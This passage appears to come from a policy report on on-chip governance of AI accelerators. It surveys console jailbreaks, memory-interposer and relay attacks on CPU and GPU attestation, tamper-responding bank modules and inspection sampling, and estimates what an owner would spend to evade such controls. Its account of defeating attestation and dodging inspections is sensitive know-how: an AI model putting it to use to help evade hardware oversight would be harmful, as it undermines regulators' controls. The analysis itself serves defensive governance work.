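With millions of consoles on the market, *F*/*N* is close to zero, so *c*, the cost of attacking each further console, has to exceed $600 almost by itself. Engineers can check a design against this target, which makes it more useful than "unbreakable". It is also why Microsoft didn't try to stop attackers who had a semiconductor laboratory.

A group with such equipment seems to have attacked the chip. 3mdeb writes that Chen described a group who bought several consoles, removed the chip's layers one at a time and worked out where to destroy the parts that protected it. The brief account says that they succeeded, while Chen's abstract says that nobody had yet cracked the console for piracy or cheating. Both can be true if the attack cost more than any pirate would pay.

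Microsoft also gave people a legitimate way to run some kinds of home-made app on the console, called Developer Mode. Many people use it for emulators, which play games from older machines. Windows Central's *The original Xbox One has reportedly been jailbroken* notes that parts of the Xbox community therefore saw hacking the console as unnecessary. Hobbyists who want to run their own programs do much of the difficult research on consoles, and pirates can then reuse it. Pirates may have to do that research themselves if hobbyists already have what they want.

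Governments could copy this idea by making licences for legitimate research cheap and easy to get. Academics and small companies would then have less reason to look for a way around the lock. Smugglers, who can't get a licence, would still look for one, but they would have fewer published results to build on.

### The defeat of 2026

In March 2026 the security researcher Markus Gaasedelen told the RE//verse conference that he had broken the boot ROM of the original Xbox One. He used fault injection, which also worked on AMD's secure processor and Nvidia's mining card. The console went on sale in November 2013, so its boot protection lasted more than 12 years. TechSpot's *Hacker unveils exploit cracks unbreakable Xbox One silicon* calls it the first public, reproducible breach of the console's hardware defences.

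The attack appears to defeat that model's security completely. OpenCritic's *The Xbox One, Once Dubbed Microsoft's "Most Secure Product Ever"* reports that it allows unsigned code "at every level" and gives access to the security processor, which makes it possible to decrypt games and firmware. Schneier (2026), in *Microsoft Xbox One Hacked*, relays an account of the attack, which Microsoft cannot patch because it targets the silicon itself.

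Gaasedelen said his findings apply only to the 2013 model. KitGuru's *After 12 years the Xbox One has been hacked* lists the Xbox One S, Xbox One X and current Xbox Series consoles as unaffected. Microsoft introduced the One S in 2016, so it had replaced the broken design long before anyone announced the break.

The best evidence that the Xbox One's security was good comes from Gaasedelen, who broke it. In the abstract of his talk, which appears in Thinkst's *Hacking the Xbox One*, he calls the boot ROM "an unprecedented escalation in platform security". Its designers had expected repeated fault injection and added ways to detect it. He could also observe so little of the chip's activity that he had to develop new tools to study it. A senior Microsoft security manager had once called the console perhaps the most secure device anywhere, and that claim has held up better than most such claims.

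The two consoles compare as follows:

| Question | Nintendo Switch | Xbox One, 2013 model |
|---|---|---|
| What did the lock protect? | A ban on unapproved software | The same, plus the keys to games and firmware |
| What access did the defeat require? | Possession, with no laboratory | Possession, physical modification and rare skill |
| How long did the lock hold? | 13 months | More than 12 years |
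| Could the maker repair it after sale? | No, but it corrected later units | No, but later models are unaffected |
| Did the defeat spread cheaply? | Yes, to every early unit | Each console needs its own physical work |

Neither company could repair its boot ROM, so both defeats were permanent. Microsoft's better design lasted 11 years longer than Nintendo's, and attacking each console takes much more effort. TweakTown's *12 years after release, the Xbox One has finally been hacked* predicts that the attack's difficulty will limit it mostly to research.

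Microsoft may still be meeting its target. If modifying one console took ten hours of a technician's time at $60 an hour, it would cost $600, and the owner would do about as well to buy the games. The same ten hours would add only 1.6% to the cost of a $37,500 accelerator. Protection that takes the same amount of work to break can therefore be strong enough for a console but far too weak for an AI chip.

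The cost of attacking each console may also fall. Sellers turned a fault-injection attack on the Xbox 360 into small add-on boards that hobbyists could fit, and Kate's board for Nvidia's mining card cost about $10. Whether anyone makes a similar board for the 2013 Xbox One probably depends on whether there is still enough demand.

### Banning a console from the network

A console maker that can't fix a security flaw in a console can still deny it online service. Engadget, citing Ars Technica, noted that Nintendo might be able to detect hacked Switches and block them from online play. In such a scheme, each console identifies itself when it connects, and the company's servers reject any console on a blocklist. This works even if the console's boot ROM can't be fixed, because the hacker doesn't control the servers.

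The company first has to know which consoles to ban, and a hacked console can give false reports about its own software. The company can look for signs that are harder to hide, such as one copy of a game appearing on hundreds of consoles. A hacker may also copy the identity of a console that isn't banned. O'Gara and colleagues worry about the same problem with location checks.

Most importantly, a ban works only if the owner wants the service. Bans should work well against the cheating that GamesIndustry.biz worried about, because cheaters need other people to play against, but less well against somebody who plays pirated games alone.

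An AI developer with its own cluster is more like the solitary pirate, because it can train a model without connecting to the vendor or any regulator. Refusing to renew a licence differs from a ban because the accelerator itself has to enforce the refusal. Once the owner has broken the licence check, the chip will keep working even if the regulator refuses to renew the licence.

A real equivalent would withhold something that the owner needs and must get from others. A vendor could deny repairs, spare parts and new software to a cluster whose chips fail their checks, and customers could refuse to rent it. This might seriously hurt a cloud company that sells to cautious foreign customers, but not a buyer of smuggled chips.

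### How far the comparison goes

Console hackers mostly work for small rewards. KitGuru reports that Gaasedelen was interested in the technical challenge and in keeping old consoles repairable, and Temkin's group wanted to run its own software. An owner who unlocks a console might save $600 on games. The owner of the 8,000 accelerators that reached Russia had $300 million of hardware at stake, which is 500,000 times as much. The Xbox One's 12 years are therefore encouraging evidence that a lock can hold against skilled enthusiasts, but much weaker evidence of how long it would have held against a company that could hire twenty of them.

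The Xbox One may also have attracted fewer attackers than its rivals, because it sold poorly by console standards and Developer Mode had removed one of the main reasons to attack it. But its reputation for being unbreakable also attracted people who enjoy that kind of challenge. It's hard to know how these effects balance, but 12 years is so much longer than consoles usually resist attack that good design must explain a large part of it.

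Console research is also unusually public. Anyone can buy a console for a few hundred dollars, and hobbyists gain status by publishing what they find. The people who discovered the Switch's flaw told Nintendo in time for it to change later units. Few hobbyists can afford a data-centre accelerator, and a company that found a way to unlock its own accelerators would have strong reason to keep the method secret. A regulator could then trust the lock for years after it had stopped working, which is a good argument for the public prize that CNAS proposes.

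Console makers can also tolerate some failure. If 1% of those 14 million Switch owners had pirated their games, Nintendo would have lost some sales and carried on. But 1% of 14 million is 140,000, and a cluster of that many unlocked accelerators would be larger than the training cluster O'Gara and colleagues attribute to a frontier developer. An export-control agency can tolerate leaks of a few hundred chips to scattered buyers, but it can't as easily tolerate a method that one buyer can apply to every chip it owns.

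Accelerators are easier to protect than consoles in some ways. A console has to be cheap, and its maker may already be losing money on each one, which leaves little room to spend more on security. Spending 1% of a $37,500 accelerator's price on protection would provide $375 per chip, about as much as a whole console costs. Accelerators also have far fewer buyers, and a regulator can visit the large buyers.

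The accelerator is harder to secure in another respect, because its customers must be able to write and run their own programs. The Xbox One can block nearly all unapproved software, but an accelerator that did so would be useless. An accelerator can require signed firmware, as Nvidia's already do, but it must run the owner's code on top of that firmware, and the owner could use any of that code to look for a flaw.

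Microsoft reached this standard on its third console, 12 years after its first, and with detailed public accounts of how hackers had beaten the other two. Designers of the first governed accelerators would have no such history to learn from. If the accelerators' security turned out more like that of the first Xbox, owners could keep using the flawed chips for years.

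## Attestation when the owner holds the server

A governed accelerator has to run its owner's programs, so a regulator who wants to know what they do needs a way to check remotely, and attestation is the obvious candidate. Cloud customers already use it to confirm that an Nvidia GPU is genuine, that its firmware is approved and that the server around it protects their data. But in the twelve months to September 2026, researchers published four attacks on the server's part of the attestation. Each requires access to the inside of the server and equipment costing no more than about $1,000.

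### Two chips, two signatures

An AI server's ordinary processors run the owner's program, which sends most of the arithmetic to the GPUs. Nertney and Mandakolathur explain that Nvidia's confidential computing works only with a server processor that has its own protections, either Intel's TDX or AMD's SEV, preferably in a stronger version called SEV-SNP. These processors run the customer's program in a protected virtual machine, a computer simulated in software, and encrypt the virtual machine's memory. Intel describes the protected areas on the processor and the GPU as independent, so a customer needs an attestation from each.

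The processor's attestation covers the virtual machine. When the virtual machine starts, the processor calculates a measurement, a short fingerprint of the software being loaded. Any change to the software changes the measurement. The processor signs the measurement with its attestation key, and a chain of certificates links that key to Intel or AMD.

The GPU's attestation covers the GPU itself. Nertney (2023), in *Confidential Compute on NVIDIA Hopper H100*, describes how it works:

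1. At the factory, Nvidia burns a unique private identity key into the chip's fuses. It keeps the matching public key and destroys every other copy of the private one.
2. At each full reset, the GPU generates an attestation key and uses its identity key to sign a certificate for it. Further certificates link the identity key to Nvidia.
3. The person checking the GPU sends it a fresh random number of at least 128 bits.
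4. The GPU gathers measurements of its firmware and settings, adds the random number and signs the result with the attestation key.
5. Nvidia's attestation service checks the random number, the signature and the certificates, including whether Nvidia has revoked any of them. It then compares the measurements with reference values for approved versions.

As in authenticated debug, the random number stops anyone from reusing an old reply.

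Nvidia's driver, the software that operates the GPU, runs inside the protected virtual machine. It sets up a secret key with the GPU, encrypts the traffic between them and lets programs use the GPU only after attestation succeeds. So blocking an unapproved GPU depends on software that the processor has to protect.

| | Server processor | Nvidia GPU |
|---|---|---|
| Certificates lead to | Intel or AMD | Nvidia |
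| Signed statement covers | Software in the protected virtual machine | The GPU's identity, firmware and settings |
| Main memory | Separate modules on the server's board | In the same package as the chip |

Intel offers a service that combines the two, checking the processor's statement itself and forwarding the GPU's to Nvidia. If Nvidia's service is down, the customer gets no result at all. Such an outage is a nuisance for a cloud customer, but it could shut down a law-abiding data centre if licence renewals depended on the same service.

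The governance proposals rely on different halves of this system. A location check needs only the GPU's key, provided the GPU signs the challenge itself. A regulator checking for outdated firmware can use the GPU's statement. But the GPU's measurements cover Nvidia's firmware, not the owner's program, so a developer who wants to prove something about a training run also needs the processor's statement.

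Whoever runs the server decides whether to turn on confidential mode, and the GPU works normally without it. Attestation is therefore voluntary unless a regulator requires it.

### Four attacks on server memory

Server memory comes in replaceable modules. The processor encrypts the data it stores there, but an owner can still reach the connection between the processor and the modules. In all four studies, researchers placed a small circuit board called an interposer on that connection.

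The encryption has known limits. The Hacker News (2025) reports that Intel and AMD's method always encrypts the same data to the same result. Nertney calls this "unacceptable" on the link between processor and GPU, because an observer could learn from the repetition. Nvidia varies the encryption with every message on that link. Intel and AMD have far more data to protect, and to cover a cloud server's large memory, their designs also leave out freshness, a guarantee that the processor is reading the latest value.

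WireTap, from Georgia Tech and Purdue University, infers secrets by observing the encrypted traffic. Battering RAM, from KU Leuven, the University of Birmingham and others, tampers with the traffic to bypass the processor's protections. TEE.fail extends WireTap's approach to DDR5, the type of memory in current servers. DDRop makes the processor treat old data as current.

| Attack | Published | Protections affected | Stated equipment cost | Effect on attestation |
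|---|---|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM | Autumn 2025 | Intel SGX, AMD SEV-SNP | About $50 | Compromised |
| WireTap | Autumn 2025 | Intel SGX | Up to $1,000 | Exposed an Intel attestation key |
| TEE.fail | October 2025 | Intel SGX and TDX, AMD SEV-SNP | Under $1,000 | Exposed attestation keys |
| DDRop | September 2026 | Intel SGX and TDX, AMD SEV-SNP | Under $200 | Forged a measurement on TDX |

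Keysight's *Security Highlight* (2025) gives the cost range for the first two, and KU Leuven put the cost of its own device at less than €50. All four sets of equipment are standard on ENISA's scale. The figures exclude the researchers' time and skill, which belong in *F*, the one-off cost of a defeat.

Battering RAM and WireTap worked only on DDR4, an older type of memory. *TEE.fail* (2025) reports that the two attacks were specific to Intel's third-generation Xeon processors. The Battering RAM researchers told SecurityWeek that a more advanced interposer might work on DDR5, the memory in newer servers, because nobody had fixed the underlying problem. Within weeks, TEE.fail could read DDR5 traffic, and within a year DDRop could interfere with it.

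TEE.fail is the most worrying of the four for governance because it extracted attestation keys, in some cases from fully updated machines that the vendors' systems still listed as trusted. Someone with such a key can sign a statement that a program is running in a protected virtual machine when it isn't. The affected Intel processors include the Xeon 6 and go back to the fourth generation, which first went on sale in 2023, less than three years before the attack.

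The researchers also used the stolen keys against Nvidia's confidential computing. They explain in SecurityWeek's *New Attack Targets DDR5 Memory to Steal Keys* that GPU attestation relies on the protected virtual machine as its "trust anchor", so it fails when an attacker can fake that machine. An attacker could then run AI workloads on the GPU without the protections that attestation is supposed to prove.

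These keys came from the processors. The published accounts don't describe anyone extracting the identity key from a GPU, so a regulator could still learn that a genuine Nvidia chip with approved firmware had signed a reply. But the regulator would lose any assurance about the software using that chip. This leaves location checks fairly sound but badly weakens proposals to verify training runs.

Researchers at Google and three European universities, including KU Leuven, developed the DDRop attack. According to The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026), the attacker must already control the server's software and needs brief access to the hardware. An outsider would find it hard to get both, but the server's owner already has them.

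On Intel's TDX, the researchers overwrote the measurement that shows a virtual machine started in a trusted state, so a machine under the attacker's control could pass as approved. They also switched a protected virtual machine into debug mode, copied its memory and then restored the machine so that it showed no sign of tampering. They demonstrated the debug attack only in TDX's default mode, but it means that an accurate report that debugging is off may not rule out that someone turned it on earlier.

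The two DDR5 attacks have different economics. A stolen key works away from the machine it came from, so after one extraction the owner can sign as many false statements as they like in that processor's name. In DDRop the genuine processor signs a false measurement, so the owner has to tamper with each server. For 100,000 accelerators in 12,500 servers, with one interposer each, the equipment would cost

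12,500 × $200 = $2.5 million

which is less than 0.1% of the $3.75 billion that the accelerators might be worth. A laboratory demonstration is not a product that runs reliably in thousands of servers, and making it one could cost much more. But the owner has plenty of room in the budget.

The Hacker News found no evidence in October 2025 that anyone had used TEE.fail outside the laboratory. This is mildly reassuring for cloud customers but less informative about owners, because an owner who deceives a regulator on their own premises leaves no victim to report it.

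Attestation can also fail without an interposer. Tom's Hardware reports on Fabricked, a 2026 attack that exploits flaws in how AMD's server processors set up their memory connections at start-up. A dishonest operator could use it to read protected memory and forge attestation reports without touching the hardware. The researchers said it worked every time.

### Why the vendors left physical attacks out

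Intel and AMD responded to the 2025 studies by saying that physical attacks were outside their threat models. The Hacker News (2025) reports that Arm, whose designs many other processors use, took the same position on Battering RAM. AMD declined to fix TEE.fail, and its *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing* takes the same position in response to a report from the Battering RAM team. Keysight notes that confidential computing has always excluded such attacks, so the vendors did not invent the exclusion in response to these studies.

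The position is reasonable for cloud customers. The Battering RAM paper lists the realistic attackers as rogue employees, data-centre technicians, law enforcement and people who tamper with memory modules before delivery. A large cloud company can guard against most of these with locked rooms, background checks and careful purchasing. Stopping Battering RAM in the processor would require redesigning the memory encryption, and the software countermeasures that the TEE.fail paper recommends are likely to be expensive. Most customers would probably prefer cheaper, faster servers without these protections.

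A regulator can't rely on locked server rooms, because the company under inspection controls them. If Intel and AMD don't promise that attestation holds up against an owner with a $200 circuit board, a passing result shows little about any owner who might use one. Attestation is still useful for checking a company that would never open its servers, perhaps because too many employees would have to know. This case fits CNAS's minimally adversarial setting.

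Nvidia's stated goals don't quite match its partners'. Nertney and Mandakolathur specify that interposers on server memory should not be able to leak data or code. But they also explain that the processor makers' features protect that data, and those companies exclude such attacks from their threat models. The paper was last updated in August 2025, shortly before the first of the four studies, so it may simply be out of date. A regulator should read the threat model of every company in the chain and assume that the weakest one applies to the whole system.

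Soldering the memory to the board is one possible fix, but a reader commenting on Schneier (2025), *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, objected that a remote customer has no reasonable way to confirm it through attestation. Attestations are signed statements about software and settings, so they also can't show whether somebody has added a circuit board.

Chip makers can add more physical protection when they think buyers will pay for it. AMD is adding some to its Versal Gen 2 chips, according to *AMD is adding tamper-resistant hardware to its chips* (Amir, 2026). The server processors in these studies seem to have no comparable protection for their memory connections.

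### A genuine reply from the wrong machine

Attestation is also vulnerable to relay attacks, which don't require stealing a key from the processor. In these attacks, a compromised machine forwards the challenge to an uncompromised one and returns the reply as its own. The fresh random number in the challenge doesn't prevent this, because the uncompromised machine signs it as usual.

The usual defence is to tie the attestation to an encrypted connection, so that the machine proving what software it runs is also the one receiving the data. Engineers do this by adding attestation to TLS, the protocol that secures most web traffic. Muhammad Usama Sardar, a researcher at TU Dresden, led a study that tested this defence with formal verification, which checks a mathematical model of a protocol for possible attacks. SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental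 flaw* (2026) reports that his team tested seven ways of tying attestation to TLS and that none prevented relaying.

In a talk that April, Sardar (2026) said the team had found the vulnerability in every implementation that performs attestation during the TLS handshake. An extensive audit by the security company Trail of Bits had not prevented it. SC Media names Meta's Private Processing system for WhatsApp among the affected products.

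The flaw's official number is CVE-2026-33697. NIST's *CVE-2026-33697 Detail* describes it in Cocos AI, a confidential-computing system for AI that runs on AMD and Intel processors. OSV's *CVE-2026-33697* (2026) gives it a severity of 7.5 out of 10 and classes the attack as complex. In Cocos, the attacker must first obtain a temporary connection key from the genuine machine, which is a substantial requirement.

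By July, Sardar had listed three draft internet standards with the same problem. Sardar also said the team was privately reporting five more flaws, three of them with a severity of 9.1.

Anjuna's *The Attested TLS Flaw Is Real* argues that the researchers broke a particular way of building the protocol, not the hardware or remote attestation itself. Anjuna sells confidential-computing software and has an interest in saying so, but the distinction is correct, and some headlines missed it when they announced that confidential computing's core trust mechanism was broken. Engineers can change a protocol without replacing chips, so this problem is easier to fix than the memory attacks. Seven methods failed, though, which suggests that the repair won't be easy, and the group writing the relevant internet standard now includes formal verification in its work.

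The study's main lesson for a regulator is that attestation can show what software a genuine machine is running without showing which machine is responding. An owner might keep a few compliant servers to answer attestation requests while others do forbidden work.

Timing the replies wouldn't expose this inside one data centre. If two servers are 100 metres apart, relaying a message by optical fibre adds a round trip of 0.2 km, which takes

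0.2 km ÷ 200,000 km/s = 0.000001 seconds

or a thousandth of a millisecond. Location checks work in whole milliseconds, so they can't notice such a small delay. They can still limit relaying between countries, where the detour is much longer.

The GPU's unique identity helps more, because a regulator with a registry can demand a reply from every chip on the list, and one uncompromised GPU can't sign for the others. This should work for counting chips, but it doesn't prove that a particular GPU did a particular piece of work. That would require a reliable link between the GPU, the program and the connection.

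### Memory inside the GPU package

An H100's memory is in the same package as the chip, so it is harder to reach than the removable modules in these four studies. This is an advantage for GPU attestation, but none of the studies tested it. Researchers had good reason to start with server memory, which is cheap and accessible, so the lack of a published attack on GPU memory is weak evidence that it would resist one.

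Independent testing of the rest of Nvidia's system is also incomplete. *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2025), by researchers at IBM and Ohio State University, describes the system as extending trust outward from the processor. Nvidia hasn't disclosed how some components work, and the researchers couldn't test them. A regulator would need access to the undisclosed designs and a laboratory willing to attack them.

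The GPU's memory also can't protect a program while the program is in server memory. Pattern Labs and Anthropic distinguish two ways to protect AI work on an accelerator, which are to build a protected environment into the accelerator or to extend one from the processor. A regulator should prefer the built-in environment if it can cover the owner's program as well as the firmware, because the proof would no longer depend on Intel's or AMD's memory encryption.

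Traffic between GPUs is unencrypted in Nvidia's protected eight-GPU Hopper servers, but Blackwell encrypts it. VentureBeat describes encryption across an entire rack in the next generation, Rubin. As with Nvidia's mining limiter, the improvement comes with new hardware and doesn't extend to chips already sold.

### Revoking keys and noticing copies

If a regulator learns that somebody has stolen a key, the vendor can revoke the key's certificate. Nvidia's service rejects a GPU's evidence if any certificate in the chain has been revoked. Nvidia documents three results for this check, "good", "revoked" and "unknown". A governance scheme would have to treat "unknown" as a failure, or an owner could benefit from blocking the answer. Nvidia also allows disconnected sites to check locally, but Nertney warns that their information about revoked keys may be out of date.

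Checking for revoked certificates is routine, and there is little reason to doubt that it works, but finding out that a key has been stolen is harder. TEE.fail reported its key extraction to the vendors, whereas an owner evading the rules would keep quiet. The machines whose keys were stolen also still looked trustworthy. No published test shows how often a regulator would discover a covert key extraction, or how long it would take.

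Revocation also works poorly against DDRop, because the processor's key is genuine and never leaves the chip. The vendor could revoke the keys of every affected processor model, but honest owners would lose theirs too. A revoked key also doesn't stop a GPU from computing unless the chip needs a licence to run.

A regulator might instead notice that one identity is in use in two places. Nvidia's existing check for replays of old replies wouldn't normally flag this. Its service stores each random number with a fingerprint of the device's public key for 24 hours, and the same server rejects a second request with the same pair. Two machines sharing a stolen key would usually receive different random numbers, so their pairs wouldn't match.

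A central registry could help detect stolen keys by comparing when and where each key is used. If responses signed with one key came from Singapore and then from Frankfurt a second later, they would need an explanation. The registry could also tie each processor key to a particular server, so that an owner with one stolen key couldn't use it for a whole fleet. There seems to be no public test of either idea on AI servers.

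Even a good registry would miss the case that worries O'Gara and colleagues, in which an owner uses a copied key to respond from the approved country while the real chip runs elsewhere. Because the real chip never responds, the registry has no duplicate to detect. Tee and Happel's fingerprints might expose the copy, but their small-scale tests don't show how well this would work against an owner trying to imitate a missing chip.

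## Tamper-responding devices, seals and inspection

The attacks on server memory all start with opening the server, and attestation can't detect this. For decades, banks have used devices that detect when they are opened. The better ones have resisted cutting, drilling and probing well, but attackers have found methods that avoid the protected parts.

### IBM's 4758

Early multi-user computers couldn't reliably keep one user's data from another, so banks moved their PINs and keys into separate security modules. The University of Cambridge's *Extracting a 3DES key from an IBM 4758* gives a short history of these modules. The first were ordinary microprocessors in strong metal cases, and opening the lid cut the power, which erased the keys. Attackers could drill through the lid instead, so manufacturers added sensors and later embedded the electronics in epoxy resin. Damaged resin would show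 that somebody had broken in, but anyone who could pass for a maintenance engineer might get through it in minutes and leave with the keys before anybody inspected it.

IBM's answer was to make the module react by itself. The 4758 was a card for an ordinary PC that cost about $4,000, and banks were its main customers. It had several layers of protection:

- **A mesh.** Four overlapping zigzag conductors ran through a flexible sheet around the electronics, and IBM embedded the sheet in a chemically similar material. Anyone removing that material would very probably break a conductor, and the module would then erase its keys.
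- **Sensors.** Extreme cold can make memory keep its contents after the power goes off, and X-rays raise a similar problem. The module erased its keys if it detected either.
- **Shielding.** Solid aluminium and a filter on the power supply reduced the stray signals that can reveal a key.

Backup batteries supplied power when the PC was off. The 4758 was the first device to reach Level 4, the top level of the US government's standard for cryptographic modules, then called FIPS 140-1. In November 2001 the Cambridge researchers knew of no successful physical attack on it.

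Erasing the keys is a very good defence for a bank, because the keys are the only thing in the module worth stealing. A smuggler wants an accelerator for its computing power, so erasing its keys achieves little unless the chip needs them to run, as it would in some flexHEG designs.

### A defeat that left the enclosure intact

On 8 November 2001, Mike Bond and Richard Clayton of the University of Cambridge published a way to extract keys from the 4758 without touching its enclosure. The module ran IBM's banking software, which allowed a series of commands that revealed enough information to calculate the keys elsewhere. In *Experience Using a Low-Cost FPGA Design to Crack DES Keys*, Clayton and Bond report that they could collect the data in one 10-minute session, leaving a few days to finish the calculation before the bank's monitoring might detect the attack. The equipment for the calculation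 cost about $1,000.

The attack needed an insider, and the University of Cambridge researchers said that perhaps three or four people in a bank had the right permissions. IBM replied that the method would be infeasible in a realistic system, because banks should limit what any one insider can do. The researchers summarized this as IBM expecting multiple locks on the door of the room. Intel and AMD make much the same assumption about servers today, but it doesn't hold when the attacker owns the server.

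IBM also said that the attack didn't affect the module's certification, and the University of Cambridge researchers agreed. The Level 4 certificate covered the hardware and firmware. The operating system had reached Level 3, and nobody had validated the banking software, although IBM supplied it free with every module. The researchers thought only a very knowledgeable buyer would understand what the certificate left out. Their complaint seems fair, since a bank would use the module through the banking software. The product name didn't show the certification level either, because IBM (2000) also sold a 4758 with weaker tamper detection and a Level 3 certificate.

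IBM released a fix in February 2002, three months after publication but more than a year after it first heard about this type of attack. IBM could fix the 4758 because the mistake was in replaceable software.

A governance module would be exposed in the same way, because it has to accept licences, firmware updates and repair requests through the owner, who can try them in any order. A regulator should therefore keep the list of commands short and have the same laboratory test the commands and the enclosure. Inspecting the enclosure afterwards wouldn't reveal this kind of attack. A 4758 would have looked untouched after Bond and Clayton extracted its keys, and so would a gaming card after software removed Nvidia's half-speed limit.

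### Certified payment terminals

Card terminals in shops are a harder test of tamper protection than bank modules, because they are cheap and sit where strangers can handle them. In *PIN Entry Device (PED) vulnerabilities*, Drimer, Murdoch and Anderson (2008) examined two of the most popular terminals in Britain, the Ingenico i3300 and the Dione Xtreme, which they bought on eBay. Both terminals had anti-tamper switches, sensor meshes and resin, and Visa had approved them.

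Neither protected customers, because the card and the terminal exchanged the card's details and the PIN without encryption, and the researchers could reach that connection without setting off the sensors. A fraudster who recorded this data could copy the card and withdraw cash. ITPro's *Chip and PIN terminals hacked* quotes the researchers as saying that an attack that "should have required $25,000" took a few household items. Recording the data properly took a couple of hundred pounds' worth of equipment and some experience in digital design.

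The full report, *Thinking inside the box* (2008), concludes that the individual protections mostly worked as intended, but that the designers had combined them badly. They used the protections mainly to guard the banks' secrets and let the customer's card details and PIN cross an exposed part of the terminal. Accelerator designers could easily repeat this mistake by sealing the GPU and leaving the server's memory exposed.

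The researchers' findings about certification were at least as worrying. The Ingenico terminal had been through what the industry called a Common Criteria evaluation, after the international system for certifying secure products. But GCHQ, the agency that oversees the system in the UK, didn't know about the device. APACS, the banks' trade association, had approved it based on a secret report. APACS wouldn't name the laboratory, release the report or withdraw the approval. Visa didn't answer the researchers' questions, and the terminals stayed in use.

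GCHQ explained that anybody could call a product "evaluated", while a "certified" product needs a public report and official oversight, a distinction few shopkeepers could have known.

The incentives also worked against security. Manufacturers chose and paid the laboratories, so a laboratory known for strictness could expect to lose business. Banks were saving perhaps $1 a card by issuing a type that couldn't encrypt the PIN. The researchers proposed that certification bodies pay $10,000 to $100,000 to anyone who found a flaw in an approved device, so that careless approvals would cost those bodies money.

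A regulator of AI chips could avoid some of this by choosing the laboratory itself, paying it from a levy on manufacturers and publishing the results. Otherwise the vendor will look for the easiest test, and the chips' owners, unlike bank customers, will be happy if inadequate chips pass. The researchers' reward would also complement the public prize that CNAS proposes.

### What the certificate levels mean

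The current version of the US standard is FIPS 140-3, set out in NIST's *Security Requirements for Cryptographic Modules* (2019). The United States and Canada both use it for government purchases, and the last certificates under the previous version moved to a historical list on 21 September 2026, according to Keyfactor's *The FIPS 140-3 Deadline*. NIST's *FIPS 140-3 Standards* explains that accredited independent laboratories test modules and a joint US-Canadian programme reviews the results.

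The standard has four levels in each of eleven areas, including software, passwords and self-tests. For physical security, atsec (2019), a testing laboratory, and AMD's *Zynq UltraScale+ MPSoC* (2024) describe the levels as follows:

| Level | Physical protection | Response to opening |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ordinary production-grade components | None |
| 2 | Opaque covering that shows signs of tampering | None |
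| 3 | Strong enclosure, protection against probing through openings, and protection or testing for abnormal temperature and voltage | Erases unprotected secrets when someone opens a cover or door |
| 4 | Detection around the whole enclosure, built-in protection against abnormal conditions, and defences against fault injection | Erases unprotected secrets when someone breaches the enclosure anywhere |

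Most of the fault-injection attacks described earlier would fall under the Level 4 requirements. Nvidia's H100 is certified at Level 2, according to *NVIDIA FIPS Validates H100 Tensor Core GPU* by Corsec, the consultancy that helped Nvidia obtain the certificate. Level 2 requires the covering to show tampering but doesn't require the chip to react. This is reasonable for a product in a guarded data centre, though it is two levels below a bank module from around 2000.

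An accelerator that reached Level 4 might still not be secure enough for on-chip governance. The levels are lists of features and tests, so they don't measure how much an attack would cost. NIST lists hackers, political activists and economic competitors among the likely attackers, and warns that meeting the standard is "not sufficient to ensure that a particular module is secure". It leaves the operator to judge whether the protection is good enough, but under on-chip governance the operator would be the adversary.

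O'Gara and colleagues suggest a similar standard for AI hardware, with regular audits. This seems worth doing, provided the standard assumes a hostile owner and covers the hardware's commands as well as its enclosure.

### Why accelerators are hard to wrap

Heat is the most obvious obstacle. IBM could encase the 4758 in solid material because a small security processor produces little heat, but an accelerator's enclosure has to let coolant in. Temperature sensors are also less useful, because an accelerator's temperature changes with its workload.

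It might help to broadcast radio waves inside the enclosure and measure how they reflect. Opening the enclosure or inserting something should change the reflection pattern. In principle this could protect a whole server or rack without wrapping each chip, but fans, moving coolant and routine vibration might change the pattern too.

Petrie and Aarne suggest sealing in spare accelerators so that nobody has to open the enclosure for every repair. The manufacturer could instead send authorised staff to open it, but those staff would become obvious targets for bribery.

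False alarms get worse with scale. Suppose that each chip's enclosure gives a false alarm once every ten years on average, which would be very good for a single device. In a cluster of 100,000 chips, that makes

100,000 ÷ 10 = 10,000

false alarms a year, or about 27 a day. If each one destroyed a $37,500 chip, the owner would lose $375 million of hardware a year, or 10% of the cluster. Each alarm might also interrupt a training run that involves thousands of other chips.

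A milder false alarm of this kind has already happened with Nvidia's Hopper GPUs, some of which can permanently switch off a faulty part of their memory and keep working. Nvidia warned customers that this repair changes the measurements the chip reports, so older drivers reject the chip during attestation even though nobody has tampered with it. Nvidia could fix this with a newer driver. If the chips had been designed to destroy themselves after a mismatch, the repair would have led to the destruction of working GPUs.

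O'Gara and colleagues list possible responses to tampering, from erasing a key the GPU needs at startup to physically destroying the chip. A chip that has lost only its key can go back to the manufacturer for a new key, so false alarms do much less damage. But an attacker may also find a way to restore the key. A regulator could reasonably start with key erasure and consider destruction only after collecting several years of data on false alarms.

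The sensors would need power even during shipping. O'Gara and colleagues compare this to refrigerated transport, which shows that industry can keep goods powered in transit. But a flat battery would look like an attack and add to the false alarms.

The cost of the enclosure is probably the smallest problem. Even an enclosure as expensive as an entire 4758 would add about 11% to the price of a $37,500 accelerator. The redesigned cooling, the spares and the lost working time would probably cost more.

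### Seals and random checks

A tamper-evident chip avoids most of these problems because it keeps working even if its seal is broken, but someone has to inspect the seal in person. FIPS 140-3 requires individually identifiable seals at Level 3 and above, so that an attacker can't break a seal and replace it with an identical one.

Inspectors don't need to look at every chip. Suppose an owner has altered 1% of a large fleet and inspectors check 300 chips at random. Each check has a 99% chance of landing on an unaltered chip, so the probability of finding at least one altered chip is

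1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 95%

Fleet size barely matters as long as the fleet is much larger than the sample, so 300 checks work about as well for a fleet of a million chips as for one of 100,000.

Inspectors will sometimes miss a good forgery. If each check of an altered chip notices the tampering only half the time, the probability falls to

1 − 0.995³⁰⁰ ≈ 78%

and they would need about 600 checks to get back to 95%.

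This is encouraging, but 1% of 100,000 chips is still 1,000, enough for a useful cluster. If the owner altered only 100 chips, 300 checks that never missed an altered chip would have just a 26% chance of finding at least one, and inspectors would need about 3,000 checks for a 95% chance. Sampling therefore works well against an owner who unlocks a large part of a fleet but poorly against a small project.

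The calculation also makes several assumptions that an owner would try to break:

- **Inspectors can reach any chip they choose, at short notice.** With a week's warning, the owner could swap the altered chips for clean ones or claim that a building is closed for repairs.
- **The choice is really random.** Suppose the fleet fills ten equal buildings and all the altered chips are in one of them. Inspectors who save time by checking 300 chips in a single building have only about a 10% chance of picking the right one.
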